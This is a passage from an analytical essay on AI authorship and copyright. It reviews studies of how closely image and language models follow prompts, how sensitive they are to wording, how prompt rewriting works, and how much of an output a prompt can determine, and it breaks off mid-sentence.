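To measure adherence, researchers break a prompt into small facts and check each one against the picture. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call these facts atoms in *GenEval 2*. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. They wrote 800 prompts with three to ten atoms each and tested eight image models. For half of the prompts, people marked which atoms each picture showed correctly. A picture passed only if every atom was correct.

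Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) got 84% of atoms right, but only 31% of its pictures passed. How well it and Alibaba's Qwen-Image did depended heavily on what the prompt asked for. Models had improved considerably since Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022).

| Share of atoms correct | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Attributes, such as colour or material | 30% | 86% | 91% |
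| Number of objects | 22% | 70% | 70% |
| Position | 12% | 60% | 70% |
| One animal acting on another | 18% | 71% | 87% |

Longer prompts were less likely to produce a faultless picture, but they put more of the user's choices into the picture. Gemini's pass rate was 58% for prompts with three atoms, 36% for six and 4% for ten. If atoms failed independently and equally often, a 58% pass rate for three atoms would mean that each had an 83% chance of being right, or about 2.5 correct atoms per picture. A 4% pass rate for ten would mean a 72% chance each, or about 7.2 correct atoms.

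Scores also depend on who or what checks the images. The original GenEval, an easier test from 2023, used software trained to recognise objects on an older collection of photographs. When one model correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the software labelled the toothbrush a bird. The software scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 75%, while human judges scored it at 93%.

### Image models in 2026

Newer models follow prompts much better. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well pictures from 18 models matched their prompts, on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, from 2025, scored 5.48, and its successor GPT Image 2 scored 8.96.

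Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 deliberately hard prompts for *GenOlympiad* to find out where the best models still fail. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best result for an image model, meeting every hard requirement in 24% of its scored pictures. OpenAI's models improved from 5% for GPT Image 1 to 15% for GPT Image 2.5. They rose from 1% to 18% on spatial and three-dimensional tasks, but only from 4% to 7% on tasks that need knowledge of the world. These figures show the limits of the models and are a poor guide to how they handle ordinary requests.

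The language model GPT-6 Astra scored 40%, higher than any image model, by writing a program that drew the picture. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning. A program can also put each object at exact coordinates, which probably helps with counting and layout. GPT-6 Astra's pictures were less attractive than those from the best image models.

Checking and correcting a picture also helps. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that turns a prompt into a list of requirements, checks the picture against the list, and then either edits what is wrong or starts again. On the GenEval 2 prompts, it raised the estimated pass rate of a small open model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, from 34% to 71%, using about 14 generations or edits per prompt. Generating 32 separate pictures and keeping the best one reached only 42%. The comparison supports the Office's view that running a prompt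 again adds little control, but it also shows how much targeted corrections can add. However, the system can only correct departures from the prompt, so if the prompt doesn't specify a cat's breed, it can't correct a breed the user didn't want.

Image models still make errors like those the Office recorded, such as the missing wood and the bunny's upright ears, but less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got about one attribute in twelve wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 59% of images generated from ten-attribute prompts would have at least one error. The best 2026 models probably do better with attributes, though they still get exact numbers and positions wrong on hard prompts.

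GenEval 2 doesn't cover two of the Office's other complaints. Its prompts contain no negatives, so it doesn't test whether asking for a party with "no cake" still produces a cake. It also checks only for what the prompt requested, so a picture of the cat could score 100% even with a human hand holding the newspaper.

### Text with many instructions

For text, researchers have mostly tested how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". When given 500 words to include, the best model used 68% of them.

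That result is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun in which current models included all 500 words. The company, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, then lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro started leaving words out at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000. The models also failed in new ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite message that the report was too long to finish. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

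An instruction to include a word is easy to follow because the word can go almost anywhere. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave models up to twelve rules at once, drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs, or keeping every word under a certain length. GPT-5.5 again did best, but with seven rules, fewer than half of its answers followed all of them. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

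The failures were nearly independent, so the chances of success multiply. A model that follows each of seven rules 90% of the time will follow all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Asking models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct their answers or try five times raised the limit by only one or two rules.

GPT-5.5 did so much better on Arize's test partly because Arize counts the share of instructions followed. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words scores 99%, but it leaves out 50 words and would fail a test that required all of them. The kind of rule matters too. Vasileva found that compliance with rules about structure, which a model has to keep track of throughout the answer, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. Across all 15 models, the average answer followed about 3.3 rules out of eight and 3.5 out of twelve, so adding four rules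 raised the number followed by only about 0.2.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews similar tests, including one by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of how the rules were formatted or where they appeared. An operator whose system prompt contains dozens of rules can therefore expect an answer to break some of them, even when none conflicts with what the user wants. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, 66% of answers followed all ten instructions according to a model acting as judge, but 21% did according to a program that checked them exactly.

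These tests provide little evidence about who authored a text, because most of the rules don't specify its sentences. A user who supplies 500 words has chosen much of a report's vocabulary, but the model still determines what the sentences mean.

### What models supply when the prompt does not say

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for details that a model adds without being asked. Its examples are "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake", which may always produce a tall, white, tiered cake. The paper contrasts this with staying neutral, but a picture of a cake has to show some colour and shape, and a pastry chef given the same order would have to choose them too. The complaint makes more sense when a model makes the same choice every time, because people who see only white, tiered cakes may not realise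 that they could have asked for something else.

Sometimes the words of a prompt contribute almost nothing. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what Midjourney produces from terms it does not recognise. They analysed more than 750,000 images and found that unrelated prompts repeatedly led to nearly the same pictures. Someone who got one of these default images might easily mistake it for a response to their prompt.

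To detect styles that nobody requested, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a vision model answer the same four yes-or-no questions about every picture, whatever the prompt. Such questions can detect habits that adherence tests miss, but only habits that researchers have thought to ask about. A picture also contains far more unrequested details than four questions can cover. For instance, the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* mentions that the cat in the Copyright Office's picture wore unrequested clothes under its robe.

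### How prompt rewriting works

Many image systems use a language model to fill some of these gaps before the image model starts. Kamath and colleagues reproduce an example, which shows the steps:

1. The user types "a photo of two backpacks".
2. The system adds instructions for turning a short prompt into a detailed one, and sends everything to a language model.
3. The language model writes a paragraph about two medium-sized backpacks standing upright, side by side on a wooden floor. One is black and smooth, and the other is navy and slightly rugged. They have zipped compartments and neatly hanging straps, and the lighting is soft.
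4. The image model generates the picture from that paragraph.

The user specified a photograph, backpacks, and the number two. By a rough count, the language model added eleven more details, so the user supplied about a fifth of the details in the final text. The rewriting took no decisions away from the user, because without it the image model, rather than the language model, would have determined the colours and the floor.

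The user loses something if the rewriting changes what they asked for or misreads what they meant. The rewriter's instructions in *Lens* (2026), an image model, are meant to prevent this by forbidding it to change any object, attribute or action the user described, or to add important new objects. If a prompt is already detailed enough, the rewriter should leave it alone or make only minimal edits. The rewriter in *PromptEnhancer* (2025) has more room to guess, since its instructions include considering "potential user intent".

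Evidence suggests that rewriting a user's prompt improves adherence to it, although the U.S. Copyright Office sees rewriting as a further loss of control. Kamath and colleagues compared pictures made with and without rewriting, judging both against the user's original words. Rewriting raised the pass rate from 27% to 36% for Qwen-Image and from 15% to 30% for FLUX.1-dev, but only from 31% to 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The pictures included more of what people had asked for, but were not necessarily closer to what they had imagined.

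Hu and colleagues found a larger effect on their hard prompts. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised GPT Image 2.5's score from 15% to 33%. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer, made almost no difference, and on spatial tasks even GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting lowered the score, from 18% to 13%. The biggest gain, from 7% to 56%, was on prompts that need a calculation, such as the one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The language model can presumably work out suitable numbers before the image model draws the dice.

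Twenty-three dice can add up to 131 in about 1.56 million ways. The user chose the total, and the language model or the image model determined which combination appeared. So a picture can follow the prompt perfectly even though the user did not decide what any of the dice would show.

### Counting the decisions in one prompt

The same kind of count is possible for an ordinary picture, such as one made from the prompt "an old fisherman mending a net on a quay". In the table below, a feature is fixed if a short description of it would be the same for every picture that follows the prompt, narrowed if the prompt rules out many possibilities but leaves a real choice, and open if the prompt hardly affects it.

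The longer prompt asks for "a watercolour of an old fisherman with a white beard and a yellow oilskin coat, sitting on a crate at the left of the picture and mending a green net, on a quay at dawn in light fog, seen from the side at eye level, with the light coming from the right".

| Feature | 9-word prompt | 52-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Fixed | Fixed |
| Activity | Fixed | Fixed |
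| Place | Fixed | Fixed |
| Age | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Clothes | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Pose | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Background | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Face | Open | Narrowed |
| Overall colours | Open | Narrowed |
| Colour of the net | Open | Fixed |
| Time of day | Open | Fixed |
| Weather | Open | Fixed |
| Direction of the light | Open | Fixed |
| Viewpoint | Open | Fixed |
| Position in the frame | Open | Fixed |
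| Medium | Open | Fixed |

The short prompt fixes three of the sixteen features, narrows four and leaves nine open, while the long one fixes ten and narrows the other six. But the long prompt also introduces new details that it doesn't specify, such as the size and construction of the crate, the cut and creases of the coat, the length of the beard, and how much the fog hides each boat. Counting these as four more features brings the total to twenty, with four left open.

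The number of details the prompt decides therefore depends on how finely the picture's details are listed. The word "green," for example, sets the color but not the shade. The prompt decides most of what a person would mention when describing the picture over the phone, but very little of what an artist would need to know to copy it.

The output also depends on how reliably the model follows the prompt. If it got each of the ten fixed features right 90% of the time, a picture would include nine of them on average, and about 35% of pictures would include all ten. If it followed the prompt perfectly, every picture would include all ten, but the prompt still wouldn't determine the creases in the coat.

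### What better adherence does to the Office's argument

The Office's argument relies partly on models ignoring instructions, and that part has already weakened. It was reasonable to doubt that a prompt controlled a picture when models regularly left out details the user had requested. Leading models now usually include a requested yellow coat or white beard, and the remaining errors are easier to correct.

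Better adherence to a prompt does not determine details that the prompt leaves out. Only the user can specify those, by adding words or other input, such as a drawing.

A prompt can leave gaps, however, without defeating a claim to copyright. Under the US Copyright Office's notice *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a human author need only have "determined sufficient expressive elements." The 52-word prompt settled many of the choices that counted in Sarony's favour, such as pose, costume and light, but almost none of the finer details, such as the outline of the coat and the marks of the brush. A judge's view of how much the prompt had settled could therefore depend on which of these the judge looked for.

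## How far small changes of wording change the output

If replacing "dusk" with "twilight" in a prompt moves a lighthouse across the frame, the user's choice of word has influenced the picture but not directed it, because nobody would choose "twilight" in order to move a lighthouse. The US Copyright Office does not require authors to foresee a finished work, but people can direct a work through words only if they have some idea of what a change of words will do. That is hard to predict when small changes of wording can greatly alter the output.

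In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a user study on designing textures, participants found that Google's image model Nano Banana followed them faithfully when they could put a target into words, but said it was difficult to imagine a result before seeing it. Language models are also poor at predicting results. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), they can write variants of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best.

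Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by writing the same request in several ways, changing only its format, order or phrasing, and comparing the results. Careful researchers also run each version more than once, since some of the outputs would differ even if the prompt stayed the same.

### Large swings from formatting, and the dispute over scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only its formatting, such as capitals ("Passage:" to "PASSAGE:"), spacing, separators and numbering style. They defined the spread as a model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points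 and a maximum of 56.

A format that suited one model often did not suit another. About 14% of the time, changing the format reversed which of two sizes of LLaMA-2 scored higher, with a gap of at least two points both before and after the change. Users therefore could not learn a general rule for choosing a format.

Some of these swings can come from how researchers score answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly treated the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that both this method and software that looks for exact wording often mark good answers as wrong. A model about to write "The correct option is B" may give a bare "B" little probability as the next token. A prompt that invites full sentences would then lower the model's score without making its answers worse.

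Hua and colleagues gave seven models six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each set. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

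The results for mathematics support Hua and colleagues' explanation. The usual scoring software for mathematics already recognised equivalent expressions, and its scores varied about as little with wording as the judge's did. Hua and colleagues did not rescore the 2023 experiments, so their study does not show how much of the 76-point spread was real.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

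Rewording a prompt can change a model's individual answers while its average accuracy stays level, as Meincke and colleagues found with polite and commanding requests. If a model got 90 out of 100 questions right with each of two wordings but missed a different ten each time, twenty answers would change between right and wrong.

Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set. For 73% of the questions, the model's answers to the 12 versions were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that wording has little effect. For the other 27%, the model was right on some versions and wrong on others. The average across versions doesn't show which result a person who asks one of these questions once will get. Some of the differences might have occurred without any rewording, since a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature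 zero.

A common statistical test can also miss these changes. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) used McNemar's test and found no significant difference between answers to reworded reasoning questions. The test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other, so it would find no significant difference if 30 answers went from right to wrong and another 30 from wrong to right.

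Wording seems to matter most when a model's top answers are almost equally probable, because a small change in the prompt can then change which one it gives. Such a change is unlikely to overturn an answer that is much more probable than the rest. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the school science questions, but on only 52% of a set of graduate-level ones.

It is also hard to predict which questions a wording will affect. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every question. The interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions.

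Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. For two prompts with the same meaning, the change in the log probability of the next token is at most about

size of the gradient × distance between the prompts inside the model.

Rewording a prompt can change the probability of an output only up to a limit. That limit depends on the gradient, which measures how steeply the probability responds to a change in the input, and on how far apart the model places the two wordings. Language models tend to scatter prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them closely, so the limit is high. A high limit does not prove that a large change occurs, but Liu and Chu found that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

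Training can make models less sensitive to wording. When Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of the same tasks, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters. Methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual questions in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

### Harmless and consequential differences

Rewording a request can produce a different but equally good answer, such as a summary that presents the same facts in another order. Sensitivity to wording is harmless in such cases, but it matters when the rewording changes a decision.

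*What's the Difference?* (2025) put 500 opinion questions to a language model and changed only the separator between parts of the prompt. With a line break, the model agreed about half the time. With a pair of vertical bars, it disagreed in 92% of its answers. The bars also appeared in 23% of the answers.

Wording can also change a model's verdict when it evaluates another model's work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two judging prompts, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for "a fair and unbiased evaluator". Over 20 trials per question, switching prompts changed the majority verdict on several of ten questions. The test was small, and the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so phrasing was not the only difference. The second prompt mostly made verdicts less consistent, especially on already borderline questions, as one would expect if wording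 mainly affects close decisions.

Whether a difference is harmless depends on what the output is for. If changing "dusk" to "twilight" in a prompt produces a different lighthouse story, a magazine might be equally happy with either version, but the two contain different expressive elements. A user who thought the words were interchangeable did not choose between the stories by choosing a word. Creative work also involves many decisions between options that fit the prompt equally well, such as whether to put a tower on the left or the right, and a trivial change of wording might affect many of them at once. Most experiments on prompt sensitivity mark answers as right or wrong, so even a perfect result would not show that users control the expression in a story or picture.

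### When a model ignores a real difference

A model can also be too insensitive to wording and miss distinctions that the user meant to make. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on programming tasks, with small edits that changed what the program had to do, such as reversing a condition or replacing a unit. Fewer than half of the models adapted. The study suggests that the others fell back on memorised solutions.

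A good test therefore has to measure how the output responds both to rewording that changes the meaning and to rewording that keeps it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 13 image models this way in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*. Each test began with a sentence such as "a mouse chasing a cat". One variant changed the meaning, as in "a cat chasing a mouse", and another changed the word order but kept the meaning. They measured how much the content of the picture changed with each variant, then subtracted the change for the second from the change for the first. An ideal model would score 1, since its pictures would change fully when the meaning changed and not at all when it stayed the same.

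| Model | Change when the meaning changed | Change when it did not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 reacted almost as strongly to harmless rewording as to real changes in meaning. Extra training did not reliably help. On prompts comparing heights, one method raised an image model's response to real changes from 0.34 to 0.40, but raised its response to harmless ones from 0.23 to 0.53, so the model became worse at telling which changes mattered.

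*MetaLogic* (2025) compared pictures that FLUX.1-dev and DALL·E 3 produced from prompts that differed in grammar but were logically equivalent. When the prompts differed only in the order of two items, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", the pictures did not match in 54% of cases. For the most complicated rewording, the figure was 86%. The mismatches included missing and duplicated objects, which are clear errors, but also changes of position, which a new seed can also cause. The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on the effect of wording.

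Newer image models are probably better at reflecting changes of wording that alter the meaning, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image usually showed the right animal acting on the other in tests by Kamath and colleagues. There is less evidence on whether their output stays the same when the new wording means the same thing. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) used 12 prompts to repair damaged pictures and found that long prompts recovered actors' names correctly where short ones introduced errors. But the prompts also differed in their instructions, so the study shows that asking for more can help and does not isolate the effect of wording.

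### Where wording matters for recent models

Wording now matters little when a strong model answers a question with one right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert and a method of reasoning, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8% and 98.0%.

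Few of the answers behind these averages can have changed between right and wrong, because the models made so few mistakes with either prompt. GPT-5 got about 12 questions wrong with the first prompt and at most 15 with the second, so no more than 27 answers could have changed. The two smallest models scored between 56% and 64%, so many more of their answers could have changed without much effect on the average. Their averages did not differ significantly between prompts either, but Ku could not establish that they were equal to within two points.

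Models' judgements on some questions with no agreed answer also seem stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would protect first, such as an unframed watercolour left in the rain or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 reworded dilemmas, rewording did not reliably change the share of answers that put the living subject first. As with accuracy, however, the share can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

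Wording still matters when a model can complete a task in many ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each task, they generated five casual paraphrases with abbreviations, typos and incomplete sentences. Most leading models lost little accuracy on 26 airline customer-service tasks, but several models did markedly worse on 165 tasks that required things like web research and handling files.

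Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer-service system allows only a narrow set of valid actions, which limits the harm from a misreading. In web research, a slightly different reading can send the agent on a different search, and later steps build on the mistake. Their measure may understate sensitivity to wording, because it counts only a fall in average accuracy. One of their published paraphrases also makes the task easier, because it mentions Paris, while the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

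Other recent studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger size, extra training and worked examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity across 50 open models. But it measured changes in how a model combines parts of the prompt internally, which can occur even when the answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measured performance, found that the effects of wording persisted across model sizes and reasoning settings.

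The most careful measurements concern models that judge text. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 models 880 items, each with two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the instructions unchanged, and subtracted the disagreement this produced from the disagreement between wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions stayed the same, but only 79.2% when the wording changed. The average differences across models were smaller.

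| Decision | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5? | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 points |
| Is this statement correct? | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better? | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages better answers a query? | 3.4 points |

For the two comparisons at the bottom of the table, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss exceeded two points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 1.6 points on factual statements and 6.2 on coherence. The study included no OpenAI models.

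Bellibatlu and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution about *Flaw or Artifact?*, which used a model to judge answers. But the results do little to weaken its conclusion, because Hua and colleagues did not reword the judge's instructions between versions of a question, and human raters closely agreed with the judge's decisions.

Most of the coherence ratings that changed moved by one point. Someone averaging thousands of ratings could ignore that, but if an organisation used such ratings to screen applications and required a 4, the wording of its instructions could determine whether a borderline applicant passed.

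## How much of an output a prompt can determine in principle

A prompt for a lighthouse at dusk leaves the tower's position open, but a longer prompt might settle it. In theory, what matters is which outputs some prompt could produce, whether or not anyone has ever written that prompt. These outputs make up the model's reachable set. If *U* is the set of allowed prompts, and *p* is a probability high enough to count as likely, then

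reachable set = all outputs *y* for which some prompt *u* in *U* gives P(*y* | *u*) ≥ *p*.

If prompts can be any length, they can produce almost any text, because a user can paste in a novel and ask the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, therefore looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text exactly. Adding two odd tokens to an ordinary request made Llama 2 produce one famous quotation. They found no such short prompts for text that appeared online after the model's training, so a user who wants a new text word for word has to write a prompt about as long as the text itself.

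Short prompts can't reach most outputs because there are far fewer short prompts than possible outputs. Falcon, an open language model, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶. That allows about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens, but 2¹⁶⁰⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. At temperature zero each prompt gives one text, so at most about one in 2¹⁴⁴⁰ of those texts is reachable. Most of those texts are gibberish, but the same reasoning applies to pictures. It supports the U.S. Copyright Office's claim that a written description of a complex image inevitably leaves something out, however good the model. It does not show that the missing details matter, and a user needs only one picture close to the intended one.

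### Forcing a chosen word

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies whether an input can bring a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, to a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompts. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, picked a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a set of such tests if prompts of up to *k* tokens can produce the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

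| Target | Share reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer turned some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely ones. Among the targets for which the search found a prompt, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. The true shares of reachable targets may be higher, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

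Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do. It concerns a single attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Both the existing text and the prompt influence the layer's output. A target output is unreachable if

*d* > *k* × γ,

where *d* measures how far the existing text pulls the output away from the target, *k* is the number of tokens in the prompt, and γ limits how much each of them can correct. The value of γ depends on the existing text and the model's weights. If *d* were 6 and γ were 0.5, no prompt of eleven tokens or fewer could reach the target. At twelve tokens the theorem no longer rules it out, but it does not guarantee success either.

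The limit rises in proportion to the length of the prompt, which fits the intuition that longer prompts give more control. But the theorem does not cover the combined effect of a whole model's many attention layers and the other calculations between them. The experiments also tested only single-token targets. To determine a hundred-token passage, one prompt would have to make all hundred tokens come out right. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, still describe the research connecting the two fields as fragmented, with no unified framework.

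### Prompts that no person would write

Programs that search for prompts typically swap tokens and keep the changes that make the target output more probable, regardless of meaning, so the results are often gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (*Prompts have evil twins*, 2023) generated 100 answers to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another prompt that would make those answers as probable as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect". After reading the answers, GPT-4 suggested the prompt "What leads to the creation of new stars?", but the gibberish string's effect on the model was much closer to the original prompt's. Restricting the search to common English words did not produce better matches.

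These strings can also work on other models. When the researchers tested 100 of them, Google's Gemini Pro answered the original request faithfully in 75 cases and Claude 3 Haiku in 36, with GPT-4 as the judge. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns.

An output can therefore be reachable even if nobody could get it by describing it. The search also needs a target, and someone who already has the exact words of the paragraph they want doesn't need a model to write it. For questions of authorship, it would be more useful to limit the allowed prompts to those a person might write while the details are still only in their head.

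### Reaching a value and getting it on request

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that by testing ordinary requests, such as one for a story that is 25% formal. It measures one property of the output, such as formality or the number of objects in a picture. A value of that property is reachable from a given start to a conversation if some series of requests leads to it, and controllable if it is reachable from every start or, in practice, from nearly every start.

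The researchers estimate these sets by sampling. Suppose a property has *N* possible values, and the researchers ignore any value with a probability below *p*. The chance that *m* samples all miss a given one of the remaining values is at most (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. With ten values and *p* at 5%, 104 samples bring that chance below 5%. If a value has not appeared by then, the researchers can be 95% confident that these requests produce it less than one time in twenty. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works.

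The formality tests gave three small language models feedback over five turns. None could reach the whole range without examples. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach it when the first request included five examples, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the requested score and the score they had produced. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but with one request and no examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the target by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

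In tests with prompts for up to 20 objects of a given kind, the best image model tested, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. When the prompt specified a corner of the picture, the models tended to put the object in the centre instead.

In one test, researchers prompted FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, for pictures with a given colour saturation. Both models reached every level from 0 to 100%, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. A user could get any saturation by trying often enough, but asking for a particular level hardly helped. The U.S. Copyright Office's comparison with re-rolling dice is therefore accurate for saturation, but much less accurate for the number of objects, where FLUX-s had a correlation above 0.9 despite its errors.

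All these models are far smaller or older than the leading ones, which would probably do better. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their guarantees apply only to the requests, starting points and measurements chosen for each test. For several properties at once, the method needs at least as many tries as there are combinations, so six independent properties with ten levels each would take at least a million. A formality score of 0.7 also fits countless stories, so reaching it determines very little of a story's expression.

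### Measuring the human share of a text

Another approach starts from the finished text and estimates how much of it the prompt explains. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a text's probability. The less probable a text is, the higher its surprisal. They define the human share as

φ = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)) ÷ *I*(*y*),

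where *I*(*y*) is the surprisal of the output without the prompt, and *I*(*y* | *x*) is its surprisal once the model has the prompt. If a prompt reduces an article's surprisal from 1,000 bits to 400, the human share is 60%.

In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, the measure scored the person's contribution at 92.86% for an editing task and 16.14% for a piece of creative writing. Xie and colleagues also asked people which text in each of 1,500 pairs had the greater human contribution, and the measure agreed with them 95.93% of the time. The instructions made agreement more likely by defining human contribution as the share of the output's information that came from the human input, which is the idea behind the formula. Leaving out pairs with similar scores also made agreement more likely.

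The percentages are hard to take literally. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, reproduced the measure on news articles, with these average scores:

| What the prompt supplied | Human share |
|---|---|
| A complete draft to polish | 85% |
| A summary | 71% |
| A title | 54% |
| A subject | 49% |

The order is sensible, but few people would say that naming a subject in a few words contributes half of the article. The score is probably so high because a model with no prompt is unlikely to produce a news article at all, so even a vague request makes the text much more predictable.

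Amin and colleagues then found an easy way to inflate the score. They added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to requests that supplied only a title, and told the model to include them in the article. The average human share rose from 55% to 75%, above the score for supplying a summary. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so it raises the score a lot although it adds nothing to the story. In articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with such codes, the human share averaged 85% if the calculation included the whole prompt and 15% if it left out the codes.

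More fundamentally, a record of prompts and outputs does not show who wrote the prompts. Suppose a person's share would be 80% if they wrote the prompt themselves and zero if they pasted it from another model. An estimate of 40% would be wrong by 40 points either way, and any other estimate could be further off. In the Beijing case, for example, most of the terms in Li's prompt came from a forum post, but the formula would count them all as his. The logs that courts ask for have the same problem unless they show where the words came from.

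### Allen's choice in bits

The same units allow a rough comparison between choosing a picture and describing one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Jason Allen's 624 prompts gave him four images each, so he chose one of 2,496. That choice conveys at most

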